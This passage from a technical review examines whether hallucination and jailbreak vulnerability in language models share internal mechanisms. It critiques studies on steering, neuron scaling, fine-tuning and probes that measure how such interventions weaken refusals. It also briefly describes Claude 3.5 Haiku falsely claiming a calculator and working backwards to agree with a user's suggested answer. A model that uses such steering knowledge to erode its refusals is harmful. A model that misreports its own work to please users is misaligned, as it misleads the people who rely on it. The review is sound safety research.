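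Scaling the neurons may raise harmful compliance only because it damages the model and refusals are easy to damage. Gao and colleagues compared their classifiers with random neurons, but they do not report scaling random neurons. In *Steering Externalities*, even steering models to answer in JSON, a data format, lowered the refusal rate, though by less than steering for compliance.

Two of Gao and colleagues' results suggest that damage to the model isn't the whole explanation. First, suppressing the neurons reduced compliance and amplifying them increased it, whereas damage should tend to shift compliance in the same direction either way. Second, complying on FaithEval means choosing the answer that the passage supports, which requires understanding the passage. Damage should therefore reduce compliance on this test, but amplification generally increased it. The other three tests are less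 informative because a confused model might easily miss a false premise, abandon a correct answer or fail to refuse.

Amplification might also weaken refusals without any role for a tendency to comply. Scaling the H-neurons in one layer by α adds

(α − 1) Σ zⱼwⱼ

to the residual stream. If part of this sum points against the refusal direction, amplifying the neurons partly cancels refusal, whatever else the neurons do. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that the effect of steering on attack success rates correlated with a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) goes further, removing a learned direction from steering vectors in a way that preserved safety while keeping the intended effect of the steering. Researchers could try the same with H-neurons. If removing such a direction stopped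 the rise in harmful compliance but the model still accepted more false premises, the two effects would be separable.

### The control that would decide

The most useful experiment would repeat the scaling on two other sets of neurons from the same layers. One would be random neurons with the same average contribution as the H-neurons, since tripling a neuron that writes almost nothing is not a fair comparison. The other would be the close correlates that the regression left out, a control that Cavus and colleagues propose but did not run. The experimenter would measure invented answers, refusals of answerable questions, harmful compliance and general ability separately. The three explanations predict different results:

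| Cause of the effect | Scaling random neurons | Scaling correlated neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a mechanism confined to the H-neurons | little change | little change |
| a wider correlated group | little change | more invented answers and more harmful compliance |
| general damage | more of both, and lower general ability | more of both, and lower general ability |

Controls of this kind are practical. Liu and colleagues removed 50 neurons that affect refusal in Qwen3-4B, and the model's preference for words of refusal over words of agreement fell by 64 per cent. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2 per cent. The experimenter should also read the answers, because a model can stop giving stock refusals without complying. With the refusal neurons removed, the model changed the form of its response to 80 per cent of 520 harmful prompts, mostly by replacing a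 stock refusal with a warning, but it complied with only three.

The correlated neurons are harder to interpret because neurons that are active at the same times can write in different directions. If scaling them had no effect, that would show they aren't working substitutes, even though they predict hallucination equally well.

Even if both controls favoured the H-neurons, it would still be unclear whether the same neurons cause both failures. Gao and colleagues scaled the whole set at once (about 35 neurons in Gemma-3-4B), so some could produce false answers while others weaken refusals. Scaling the neurons one at a time would allow them to be ranked by their effect on invented answers and, separately, on harmful compliance. If the same neurons came top of both rankings, the two failures would share components in the strict sense.

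## Making a model more truthful can weaken its refusals

If the same neurons cause both failures in the way *H-Neurons* proposes, a model that hallucinates less should also be harder to jailbreak. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Interventions that raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model resists common misconceptions, also made it comply with more harmful requests. The researchers attribute this to attention heads that carry information about both hallucination and refusal.

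### Steering away from false answers

Inference-time intervention (ITI) and TruthX are two existing methods for making a model more truthful. ITI selects attention heads associated with true answers and shifts their activations toward true answers while the model writes. TruthX trains an autoencoder to find a truthful direction and steers the model along it. Each method raised the model's TruthfulQA score but also raised the attack success rate on AdvBench and StrongReject, two collections of harmful requests.

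With ITI, Llama-2-Chat complied with 26 per cent of AdvBench requests at 7 billion parameters, 9 per cent at 13 billion and 21 per cent at 70 billion. Mahmoud and colleagues give no figures for these models without ITI. In *ARREST*, Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026) measured 0.2 per cent for the unmodified 7-billion version, so the increase was probably large, although they used a different grader.

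Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for a single direction of hallucination. They trained a small adapter on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. An adapter of this kind changes a weight matrix W to

W + α·b·aᵀ,

where a and b are learned vectors. For an input x, it adds α(a·x)b to the layer's output, so the change always lies along b. A positive α moves the model towards false answers, and a negative α moves it away from them. The table gives their results in per cent.

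| Strength α | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject | TruthfulQA score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| −1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| −2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 15.6 |
| −3 | 27.9 | 40.9 | 20.2 |
| −4 | 68.7 | 61.3 | 23.0 |
| −5 | 74.8 | 66.5 | 26.1 |

At a strength of −2, the model gained 1.2 points on TruthfulQA and complied with 1.4 per cent more of AdvBench, which might be an acceptable trade-off. By −5 it had gained 11.7 points, but 10.5 of those came after −2, in the same range where refusals collapsed. With this direction, Mahmoud and colleagues could not improve truthfulness much without losing most refusals.

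### Why the curve turns so sharply

A refusal threshold could produce a curve like this, but the rise on AdvBench is too abrupt for steering to be eroding refusals steadily. Suppose the model refuses each harmful prompt by some margin, these margins follow a bell curve across prompts, and each unit of steering subtracts the same amount from all of them. The attack success rate would then rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but it would rise in equal steps when converted into standard deviations of the bell curve. On AdvBench, the five steps from 0 to −5 are about 0.15, 0.24, 1.43, 1.07 and 0.18. The early steps are uncertain because they rest on a handful of prompts, but the third is too large to fit this pattern.

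It seems more likely that the model itself began to behave differently at a strength of about −2 than that most AdvBench prompts have nearly the same margin. AdvBench's blunt requests do resemble one another, so a single strength could use up the margin of most of them. But StrongReject is a different collection, and its rate jumped between the same two strengths. The TruthfulQA score also barely moved before −2 and then climbed.

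The way a reply begins could make the weakening of refusals more abrupt. *Steering Externalities* reports that steering a model for harmless purposes affects the first few tokens most, making the usual openings of a refusal less likely. The rest of the reply follows from its opening, so a small change in the odds of the first words can turn a complete refusal into a complete answer.

The intervention may also have damaged the model. Some of the compliant replies open with a garbled "I'm't" or "I'm'd", which suggests that the intervention pushed the activations outside their normal range. Whether the higher TruthfulQA score is evidence against damage depends on how Mahmoud and colleagues scored it. The unmodified model scores 14.4 here and 34.8 elsewhere in their results, so the two figures must come from different scoring or different questions. If the 14.4 comes from multiple-choice questions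 with four or five options, the unmodified model did worse than guessing, which would give 20 to 25 per cent. Making its answers more random would then have raised its score to about the level it reached after the intervention.

Other work suggests damage is unlikely to be the whole cause. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering several models in random directions raised harmful compliance from zero to between 1 and 13 per cent. The 2.2 per cent at a strength of −2 is within that range, but the 74.8 per cent at −5 is far above it. The comparison is rough because the models and steering strengths differ. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" made it much easier to jailbreak, but lowered its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by only 1 point at the strongest setting. So steering can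 weaken refusals while leaving most of a model's knowledge intact.

Running a general test such as MMLU at every steering strength would help to settle this for Llama-3. So would steering just as strongly towards false answers, since Mahmoud and colleagues report only a strength of +1 in that direction. If harmful compliance also rose sharply at +5, damage to the model would be the better explanation. If it stayed near zero, the direction of steering would matter, as they propose.

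It is also doubtful that the intervention made the model more truthful in general. Mahmoud and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a question about crime and race, which the ordinary model refused to discuss. The truth-seeking version answered with crime rates for six groups, which they present as factual context. All six rates end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model almost certainly invented them. If so, the intervention replaced a refusal with a hallucination. A direction that makes a model more willing to answer could raise attack success even if it doesn't make the model more truthful.

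### Heads that support false answers and refusals

To find the source of the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues silenced one attention head at a time and measured the effect on a right and a wrong answer to the same question. If I is the fall in an answer's log-probability when a head is silenced, the head's score is

C = I(wrong) − I(right).

A positive score means the head favours the wrong answer. The scores come from 800 TruthfulQA samples, each written as a choice between options A and B. Scores for refusal were computed the same way, with a refusal as one option and a harmful reply as the other.

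In the unmodified model, the heads that favoured false answers were most active in the middle and later layers, and many of them also favoured refusal. Steering towards truthfulness weakened both groups. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that this steering suppresses heads that produce false answers and weakens refusal as a side effect.

Part of this result is unsurprising given how the prompts were selected. The refusal analysis used 157 StrongReject prompts on which the steered model had already complied. Something that supports refusal must have weakened on those prompts, or the model would have refused them. Testing prompts that the model still refused would have shown whether the same heads weakened there too.

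The A/B format is a more serious problem, because both experiments required the model to compare two options and produce a letter. Heads that match options to letters could affect both scores even if they have nothing to do with truth or harm. A third set of A/B questions, on a subject unrelated to either, would show how much of the overlap comes from the format.

They also did not compare the overlap with chance. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so two random lists of 143 heads would share about 20. They do not report the lengths of their lists, so readers cannot tell whether the overlap they describe as notable is larger than chance would produce.

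They tested the shared heads directly by patching the activations of the top 20 in the unmodified model and increasing the relative contribution of heads that do not support refusal. The attack success rate rose substantially. This is evidence that the intervention disrupted refusal, but the experiment changed two things at once and had no comparison with 20 random heads. They measured only harmful compliance, so the experiment doesn't show that the same 20 heads cause false answers. The case for a shared mechanism would be much stronger if silencing those heads had also made the model more accurate.

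### Keeping refusal out of the update

Mahmoud and colleagues extend their explanation to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data often weakens its refusals, and they think this happens because training suppresses heads that support wrong answers and, with them, refusal. Their remedy separates the two kinds of information inside the shared heads. They trained an SAE on attention outputs and used it to find features associated with refusal, then discarded any also associated with hallucination. The remaining features define a subspace S. At each training step, they removed the part of the update g that lay in S:

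g⊥ = g − Π(g),

where Π(g) is the projection of g onto S. Training could then change the model in other ways while leaving those refusal features largely alone.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on common-sense questions, once with clean data and once with 10 per cent harmful examples mixed in. "Ordinary" in the table means standard fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter, and the TruthfulQA column gives accuracy on questions with a single correct option. All figures are percentages.

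| Model | Fine-tuning | AdvBench, clean data | AdvBench, harmful examples added | TruthfulQA, clean data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 0.8 | – | 34.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | ordinary | 2.9 | 55.2 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | random features protected | 3.1 | 40.0 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | refusal features protected | 0.6 | 4.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 0.2 | – | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 0.6 | 14.0 | 43.8 |
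| Qwen2.5-7B | random features protected | 0.6 | 12.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | refusal features protected | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.3 |

The remedy works well, and the comparison with random features is the best control in the study. Protecting 100 random features in each layer helped far less when the data contained harmful examples, so the benefit depends on which features are protected. In Llama, average accuracy over seven tasks was slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, at 75.1 per cent against 76.4. The gain over fine-tuning without an adapter was about 6 points, not the 19 that Mahmoud and colleagues claim. They give that method's average as 56.2 per cent, but the seven scores they list average 68.7.

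These results give less support to their explanation of the trade-off. After ordinary fine-tuning, both models became slightly worse at TruthfulQA and slightly easier to jailbreak. If fine-tuning had weakened refusals by suppressing hallucination, TruthfulQA scores should have risen. Protecting refusal features improved both measures, so it seems possible to preserve refusals and increase truthfulness at the level of features, even if the two depend on some of the same heads.

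Mahmoud and colleagues did not apply the remedy to ITI, TruthX or the hallucination direction, the interventions that produced the trade-off. Doing so would test their account better. If they could remove the refusal features from the steering and keep the gain in truthfulness, that would show that the loss of refusals was a separable side effect.

### Two models in which one remedy helped both failures

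Jin and colleagues, whose work inspired this study, reported the opposite effect. They applied two hallucination remedies and two jailbreak defences to LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and tried each on two hallucination tests and two attacks. Results improved in all 32 comparisons. The jailbreak defences raised accuracy on the hallucination tests by 11 to 15 points, and the hallucination remedies cut attack success by 40 to 52 points.

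These results are hard to dismiss as noise because they are so consistent, but the content of the remedies explains them more simply than a shared cause does. Both jailbreak defences are prompts. One tells the model to examine the image carefully before following any instruction, and the other asks it to write down its thoughts before answering and gives examples. Either prompt could easily improve answers about a misleading picture, whatever causes jailbreaks.

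The hallucination remedies may have helped against jailbreaks for a similar reason. At least one of the attacks presents the harmful request as text within an image, and remedies for visual hallucination change how a model uses the image. They could therefore disrupt the attack before the harmfulness of the request matters. Llama-3-8B takes only text, so making it more truthful cannot help in this way. This difference might explain much of the disagreement with Mahmoud and colleagues. Testing the same remedies against text-only attacks would show whether it does.

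Jin and colleagues also don't report how often the remedies made the models refuse harmless requests. One of the defence prompts ranks safety above helpfulness, so some of the fall in attack success may come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

### Why the two losses had to converge

Their theory treats the two failures as optimisation problems with similar losses. For a jailbreak, the loss is the negative log of the probability p that the model gives to a chosen harmful output. For a hallucination, it is

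−log A + λ Σ log Aⱼ,

summed over output positions, where A is the share of attention on a chosen position in the input and the Aⱼ are the shares on all the others. Jin and colleagues let λ approach zero quickly enough for the second term to vanish. Both losses are then the negative log of a target's share, in one case a share of probability and in the other a share of attention.

They next assume that attention on each other position is a multiple ηⱼ of attention on the target. Since the shares add up to 1,

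A = 1 / (1 + Σηⱼ), so −log A = log(1 + Σηⱼ).

As Σηⱼ approaches zero, the target's share of attention approaches 1 and this loss approaches zero. If the probability of the harmful output also approaches 1, the jailbreak loss approaches zero too. The two losses converge because of these assumptions.

The same argument would link jailbreaks to almost anything. A loss that trains a model to name Paris as the capital of France is also the negative log of a target's share, and it approaches zero as the model becomes certain. This similarity doesn't show that knowing the capital of France and being jailbroken have a common cause.

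Even this limited result needs a further assumption. For probabilities, Jin and colleagues suppose that the scores of competing tokens shrink towards zero relative to the target's score. But a token with a score of zero still gets some probability, and a vocabulary contains many tokens. If the target has a score of 10 and each of 31,999 competitors has a score of zero, then

p = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 31,999) ≈ 0.41,

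and the loss is about 0.9. The target's score must also become large before the loss approaches zero.

The argument about gradients has a similar weakness. Jin and colleagues show that both gradients contain a common term describing how a change in the input alters attention. However, the chain rule puts such a term in the gradient of any loss that depends on the input through the same attention layer, including the loss on a correct answer. They measured very similar gradients in practice, but without an unrelated loss for comparison, it's unclear whether the similarity has anything to do with hallucination or jailbreaks. They also switched off image inputs for these experiments, although they tested the remedies they use to support the theory on questions and attacks involving images.

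### One kind of network, two repairs

Dasgupta and colleagues argue that hallucinations and unsafe answers have another common cause, "representational misalignment", which they define as a difference between a model's activations and those of a better-behaved reference. Their method, ARREST, trains a small external network to make one layer's activations resemble the reference's.

The method first uses probes to find the layer where the model and the reference differ most. It then trains a generator to transform the model's activations so that a second network, trained to tell them from the reference activations, cannot do so. A penalty on the squared difference between the two sets of activations also keeps them close.

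The reference for safety comes from a version of the model that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests, while the reference for accuracy comes from the same base model given both the question and the correct answer.

In Llama-2-7B, the factual version of ARREST raised the TruthfulQA score from 13.8 to 47.0 per cent and the TriviaQA score from 12.6 to 46.7 per cent. The better of its two safety versions reduced attack success on AdvBench from 84.0 to 46.0 per cent, still far above the ordinary chat model's 0.2 per cent. However, this measure counts any reply without a recognised refusal phrase as a successful attack, including refusals in less familiar words, which ARREST is partly designed to produce.

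If the same method corrects two faults, that suggests a shared cause only if the method works on a specific kind of fault. Dasgupta and colleagues trained separate networks for accuracy and safety, with different examples and different targets. Such networks can learn many kinds of transformation, so two of them could correct two unrelated faults. Similarly, fine-tuning can improve both spelling and chess, but that is no reason to think bad spelling and bad chess have the same cause.

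Their definition also makes a common cause almost unavoidable. If one model answers correctly and another answers wrongly, some of their activations must differ, at least when the prompt wording and sampling are the same. Calling each difference misalignment gives the failures a common name, but it doesn't show that the differences lie in the same components or along the same direction.

Dasgupta and colleagues found that a factual network trained on one set of questions often worked on another, and that a safety network trained on AdvBench reduced attacks from a different collection. They do not report trying the factual network on harmful requests or the safety network on factual questions. If a network trained only to correct facts also restored refusals, that would be much stronger evidence for a common cause.

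Mahmoud and colleagues used ITI to make models more truthful and found that attacks succeeded more often. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a version of ITI to make models safer, which reduced attack success on AdvBench from 84.0 to 58.8 per cent in Llama-2-7B and from 15.2 to 4.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. ITI's effect on refusal therefore depends on the direction in which its vectors shift the activations.

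### Why the signs can differ

*H-Neurons* and Jin and colleagues suggest that reducing hallucination makes a model safer, while Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it makes the model less safe. It is harder to conclude that only one side is right because harmful compliance and TruthfulQA scores can move together or in opposite directions, even in the same model. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from 13 models in earlier work, harmful compliance rose and TruthfulQA scores fell in all of them. One of those models was Llama-3 8B, in which Mahmoud and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose as TruthfulQA scores rose.

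A simple geometric example shows how this is possible. Suppose that accuracy increases with activation along a direction a, and refusal with activation along r. Steering along v at strength α changes accuracy by α(a·v) and refusal by α(r·v). If

a = (1, 0), r = (0.5, 0.866) and v = (0.6, −0.8),

then a and r have a cosine of 0.5, so they overlap considerably. Steering along a improves both accuracy and refusal. Steering along v improves accuracy by 0.6α but weakens refusal by 0.39α. The overlap between a and r is the same in both cases, and the sign depends on the intervention.

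Subtracting the part of v that lies along r avoids the trade-off in this example. The remaining vector, (0.80, −0.46), improves accuracy without affecting refusal. This works less well in real models because they have several refusal directions, and later layers can rebuild a signal that an earlier intervention left out. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that, in five of six models, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in its effect on one attack. Yet removing the part of the vectors along the refusal direction reduced their effect on attack success by only 11 to 25 per cent on average, depending on the model.

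Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, did better by learning which direction to remove. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the average attack success rate from 1.5 to 12.5 per cent. Removing the standard refusal direction from the steering vectors lowered it only to 10.8 per cent, while removing the learned direction lowered it to 2.3 per cent. They steered for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, so it is still unknown whether the method would preserve a gain in truthfulness.

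The same reasoning applies to individual heads. Silencing a head that promotes both false answers and refusals would make the model more accurate but less safe, while silencing one that promotes false answers and harmful compliance would improve both accuracy and safety. Both heads would be listed as components involved in both failures. So even if the two failures shared far more components than expected by chance, that overlap would not show whether a remedy for one failure helps or worsens the other.

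## Internal signals of error in arithmetic, code and factual answers

Most of the capability errors discussed so far have been false answers about people, events or common beliefs, and a model could have avoided many of them by declining to answer. Miscalculations and coding bugs are different because the model usually has no reason to decline. If the model still has some internal sign of the mistake, these errors may resemble jailbreaks in which a model detects that a request is harmful but complies anyway.

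### Errors in code

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, reported an early candidate for an internal error signal. One feature was active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero, array overflows and functions given the wrong type of input. When the researchers held the feature at three times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they held it at minus five times the maximum, the model gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug.

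So the feature affects how the model treats bugs, but the bugs were in code the model was reading. A model that predicts an error message for a broken program is predicting correctly, which doesn't show that it registers its own mistakes. The researchers also suspect that other features represent other kinds of error. An online response, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, praises this feature in particular but warns against naming features after the text that activates them most strongly, since much of their activity may be on something else.

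Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that predict a model's own errors. They recorded Gemma-2-2B's activations just before it began to solve short Python exercises. Their best feature for predicting wrong programs had an F1 score of 0.821, which they call reliable. (F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of errors caught.) But the model solved only 29.9 per cent of the exercises. An alarm that went off every time would have a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, so

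F1 = 2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) ≈ 0.82.

The feature did no better than that, and its AUROC was only about 0.6.

Steering the model along a direction for correct code fixed 4.04 per cent of the wrong programs and broke 14.66 per cent of the right ones. In 100 exercises, that would mean about three repairs and four new failures. Removing the direction from the model's weights broke 84 per cent of the correct programs, compared with 19 per cent when a control feature was removed. But the model then tended to write comments or nothing at all, so the direction may be needed to write any code, right or wrong.

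### Where small models calculate and where they check

The evidence on arithmetic is much better. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, judge worked solutions. In a typical prompt, the solution states that 5 + 8 = 13 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples, and the model completes a sentence about whether the solution is valid. The researchers put a wrong number in the equation, the conclusion or both. The table gives accuracy as the percentage of cases in which a model both rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct version.

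| Wrong number in | Qwen (ordinary) | Qwen (mathematical) | Llama 3.2 | Phi-3 Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the equation | 60.5 | 99.0 | 87.7 | 89.5 |
| the conclusion | 59.0 | 98.5 | 86.4 | 89.4 |
| both (the same number) | 12.4 | 3.4 | 12.3 | 41.0 |

All four models could work out 5 + 8 every time. Even so, the mathematical version of Qwen nearly always failed when the solution gave 16 twice, although it was almost perfect when the two numbers differed.

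To find out why, Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components affected the verdict. Less than 0.1 per cent of the connections were enough to reproduce the verdict, and most of these were in the middle layers, at the position of the final number. Several attention heads there attended strongly to matching digits in the equation and the conclusion. These "consistency heads" check whether the two 16s match, but not whether either equals 5 + 8.

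In the ordinary Qwen model, which has 28 layers, the consistency heads tested are in layers 12 and 13. The circuit that adds the numbers is mostly in later layers, and a linear probe could read the correct sum only there. An attention head in layer 12 can read only the output of earlier layers, so the sum is computed too late for the check to use it.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this by copying the residual stream from layer 22, at the first digit of the stated result, into layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on solutions containing the same error twice rose by around 81 per cent (presumably percentage points, from 12.4). The model remained nearly as good at catching errors that appeared only in the equation. This is strong evidence that the check can work when the right information is available. The mathematical Qwen and Phi-3 also improved significantly, but Llama did not. Phi-3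 was the only model in which probes could read the sum fairly well from the middle layers. It also caught the most repeated errors without the copying, as this explanation would predict.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested small models adding one-digit numbers. If a model wrote the calculation out again before judging it, the sum would become text available to every layer. This failure should therefore be less common in models that reason at length, but the study did not include any.

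### Errors in a model's own sums

The faulty solutions in that experiment came from the prompt. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied three-digit sums that Gemma 2 2B itself got wrong. They probed the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the model answered, for the hundreds digit of the result. Because the later layers arrange digits roughly in a circle, one of their probes used an angle:

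digit = (10 / 2π) · atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x),

where x is the activation and w₁ and w₂ are learned vectors. In the last layers, the better probes predicted the digit that the model was about to write with about 92 per cent accuracy. Other probes of the same kinds predicted the correct digit with over 90 per cent accuracy. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so a probe that is 90 per cent accurate overall must be right on at least 80 per cent of the sums that the model got wrong.

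The probe probably relies on work the model has done rather than doing the addition itself, because probes could read the two numbers being added at layer 5 but could read the correct sum only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues think the activations hold partial, noisy information about the sum, which a probe can refine better than the model's output stage does.

Sun and colleagues then built detectors that predict whether the model is about to make an error. On bare sums, most were more than 90 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The same detectors were about 85 per cent accurate on addition steps within word problems. When the researchers prompted the model to redo 178 wrong steps that a detector had flagged, it corrected 11.8 per cent of them at best.

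### A calculation, a guess and an answer worked out backwards

Claude 3.5 Haiku can produce similar-looking calculations in quite different ways. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the square root of 0.64, the attribution graph showed the model actually calculating the square root of 64. For a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, the model claimed to use a calculator it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation. It seems to have guessed. However, their method misses some computations, so the model may have used statistical knowledge, such as the fact that cosines of random numbers are often close to 1 or −1.

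In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and gotten 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggestion, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new number. The model always got the square root right, even when the user's suggestion was misleading.

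With the angle in radians, the cosine of 23,423 is about 0.755, so 0.8 happens to be correct to one decimal place. A grader who saw only that number might record a successful calculation. A wrong number could come from a failed calculation, a guess or an attempt to agree with the user. Only the last looks much like over-compliance, which is one reason not to treat all wrong answers as the same kind of failure. Lindsey and colleagues could not explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion. They also chose these examples with a clear idea of what they would find.

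### Right answers that the model does not give

Models sometimes represent the right answer to a factual question while giving a wrong one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues trained probes on a model's internal activations at the words that state its answer. For an instruction-tuned Mistral model, these probes distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the best methods based on output probabilities. The researchers also sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. For some kinds of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points, mostly where the samples did not favor the right answer.

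*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of an answer as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right one gets the higher score. It compares scores from a probe with scores from the model's output probabilities on about 1,700 questions. Knowledge measured with the probe was 40 per cent higher on average, but the gap was 57 per cent in Gemma and 14 per cent in Llama. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

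For those questions, Gekhman and colleagues had to supply the correct answer themselves. A model may be able to identify a correct answer that it can't generate, so the result supports only the claim that the model had information about the answer that it didn't use in its reply. It doesn't show that the answer was already active when the model replied.

A model can also recognise an error after making it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B whether its own TriviaQA answers were correct. It judged 98 per cent of the right answers and 68 per cent of the wrong ones to be correct. A probe on the line break after each answer predicted which errors the model would judge wrong, with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of outward signs such as stated confidence. The probe also weakly predicted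 which revised answers would be right (0.614). After the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, transplanting the activations at the line break restored error detection, so the model can use this signal.

### How well these signals transfer

To test whether one general signal marks every kind of error, Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one task and tried them on others, across ten datasets. Most probes did better than chance on new tasks, but they rarely beat a method that used only output probabilities. The exceptions were mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. The team concluded that models have several mechanisms for representing truth.

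More recent work supports this. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that directions learned from simple facts worked on other factual recall questions but largely failed when the model had to count facts or do multi-step arithmetic. At least one of the counting tasks had its own readable truth signal, so the direction learned from simple facts failed there because it didn't match that signal. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred only when their directions were similar. It calls most pairs nearly orthogonal, but its threshold is a cosine below 0.5, which is loose because random directions have cosines near zero. Some of these tasks may therefore share part of their signal.

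Sun and colleagues' detectors transferred well because both settings involved addition. Together, the results suggest that models have families of error signals, each covering related tasks. Capability errors therefore probably don't have a single mechanism that safety failures could share. For example, a link between jailbreaks and invented biographies would be little evidence of a link between jailbreaks and addition errors.

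### Lying and being mistaken

When a model states a wrong answer, finding the right one in its activations is not reliable evidence that it is lying. Sun and colleagues found that when Gemma got a sum wrong, the correct digit was usually still readable from its activations. Gemma had no apparent reason to misstate the sum. A lie also requires something that makes the model choose the falsehood over the truth.

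Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma to deceive and found features that changed its answers when ablated. Those features might control deception in particular, or they might affect any choice between True and False. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could compare questions that the model gets wrong when it tries to answer honestly with questions that it answers falsely on instruction. A feature specific to lying should be active only on the instructed falsehoods, and ablating it should restore true answers there without making the model's honest answers more accurate. Researchers would need to match the prompts carefully, because a probe could otherwise learn to detect the instruction instead of the lying.

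The cosine examples provide a more limited comparison. When the user suggested an answer, the model's false account of its working was aimed at a particular number, and changing that number changed the account. Without a suggestion, its account was also false, but the graph showed no target. The two kinds of falsehood therefore differ internally, but neither is a clear case of lying about the cosine, since nothing shows that the model represented the true value in either case.

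### False premises and transplanted refusals

In *Squish and Release*, Oh and Attie (2026) claim a direct link between hidden errors and safety. They wrote 500 chains of prompts in which professional tasks increasingly relied on a false premise. OLMo-2 7B sometimes corrected the premise early in a chain but almost never did so by the last prompt. They think the model still detects the error, but that the pressure of the conversation suppresses the signal in a safety circuit.

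The researchers recorded the activations in layers 24 to 31 while the model refused a request involving a war crime, then substituted them for its activations on the last prompt of each chain. They report that 383 of the 500 replies improved. But 320 of these only hedged before producing the document, which they grade as a failure, and the other 63 went from compliance to fully rejecting the premise. Activations from two prompts with false premises improved fewer replies (310) but moved 135 from compliance to full rejection, so the war-crime activations did better only if hedging counts as an improvement.

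The result also has a simpler explanation. OLMo-2 7B has 32 layers, numbered from 0, and it predicts its next word from the residual stream vector after layer 31. Replacing that vector with one from a refusal should make the reply start like a refusal, whatever the model represents about the premise. This would also explain why the same substitution in layers 0 to 23 had no effect, since later layers could still draw on the original conversation.

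In a useful control, Oh and Attie found that activations recorded on prompts with false premises improved 227 replies, while activations from matching prompts with true premises improved none. They conclude that the signal represents falsehood. But the model had objected to the false premises and presumably not to the true ones, so the signal could instead represent objecting to a prompt. They also don't report substituting the activations into chains whose premises were true. If the model objected to those premises too, the method would be causing over-refusal rather than revealing hidden errors.

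The study also covers only one model, and its baselines are inconsistent. It reports 99.8 per cent compliance on the last prompt in one place, but in another it counts 37 of the 500 unmodified replies as rejections.

### Undetected errors and unheeded harm

Some capability errors and safety failures are similar in that the model has relevant information in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Small models can add 5 and 8, but the sum forms too late to affect their check. Under the rewording attacks that Chua and colleagues studied, the harmfulness signal became strong only after the model had started to comply. This similarity could easily arise without any shared component, because a transformer runs its layers in a fixed order and writes one token at a time, so late information can't affect what it has already computed.

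None of these studies shows that the same components are responsible. Bertolazzi and colleagues used arithmetic to test their consistency heads, while Yin and colleagues used harmful requests to test the heads that suppress refusal. Arditi and colleagues' results count somewhat against a shared mechanism, since most models solved arithmetic problems about as well without the refusal direction. But solving a problem is different from rejecting someone else's solution, which is closer to refusing a request.

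A direct test would remove the refusal direction from Bertolazzi and colleagues' models and measure how often they still reject faulty solutions. The reverse experiment would disable the consistency heads and measure how often the models refuse harmful requests. If removing the refusal direction made a model accept wrong sums even though it could still calculate the correct answers, rejecting an error and refusing a harmful request would share a component. If neither intervention affected the other behaviour, the resemblance would probably come from the order in which transformers compute.

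## Training on wrong answers can produce malicious behaviour

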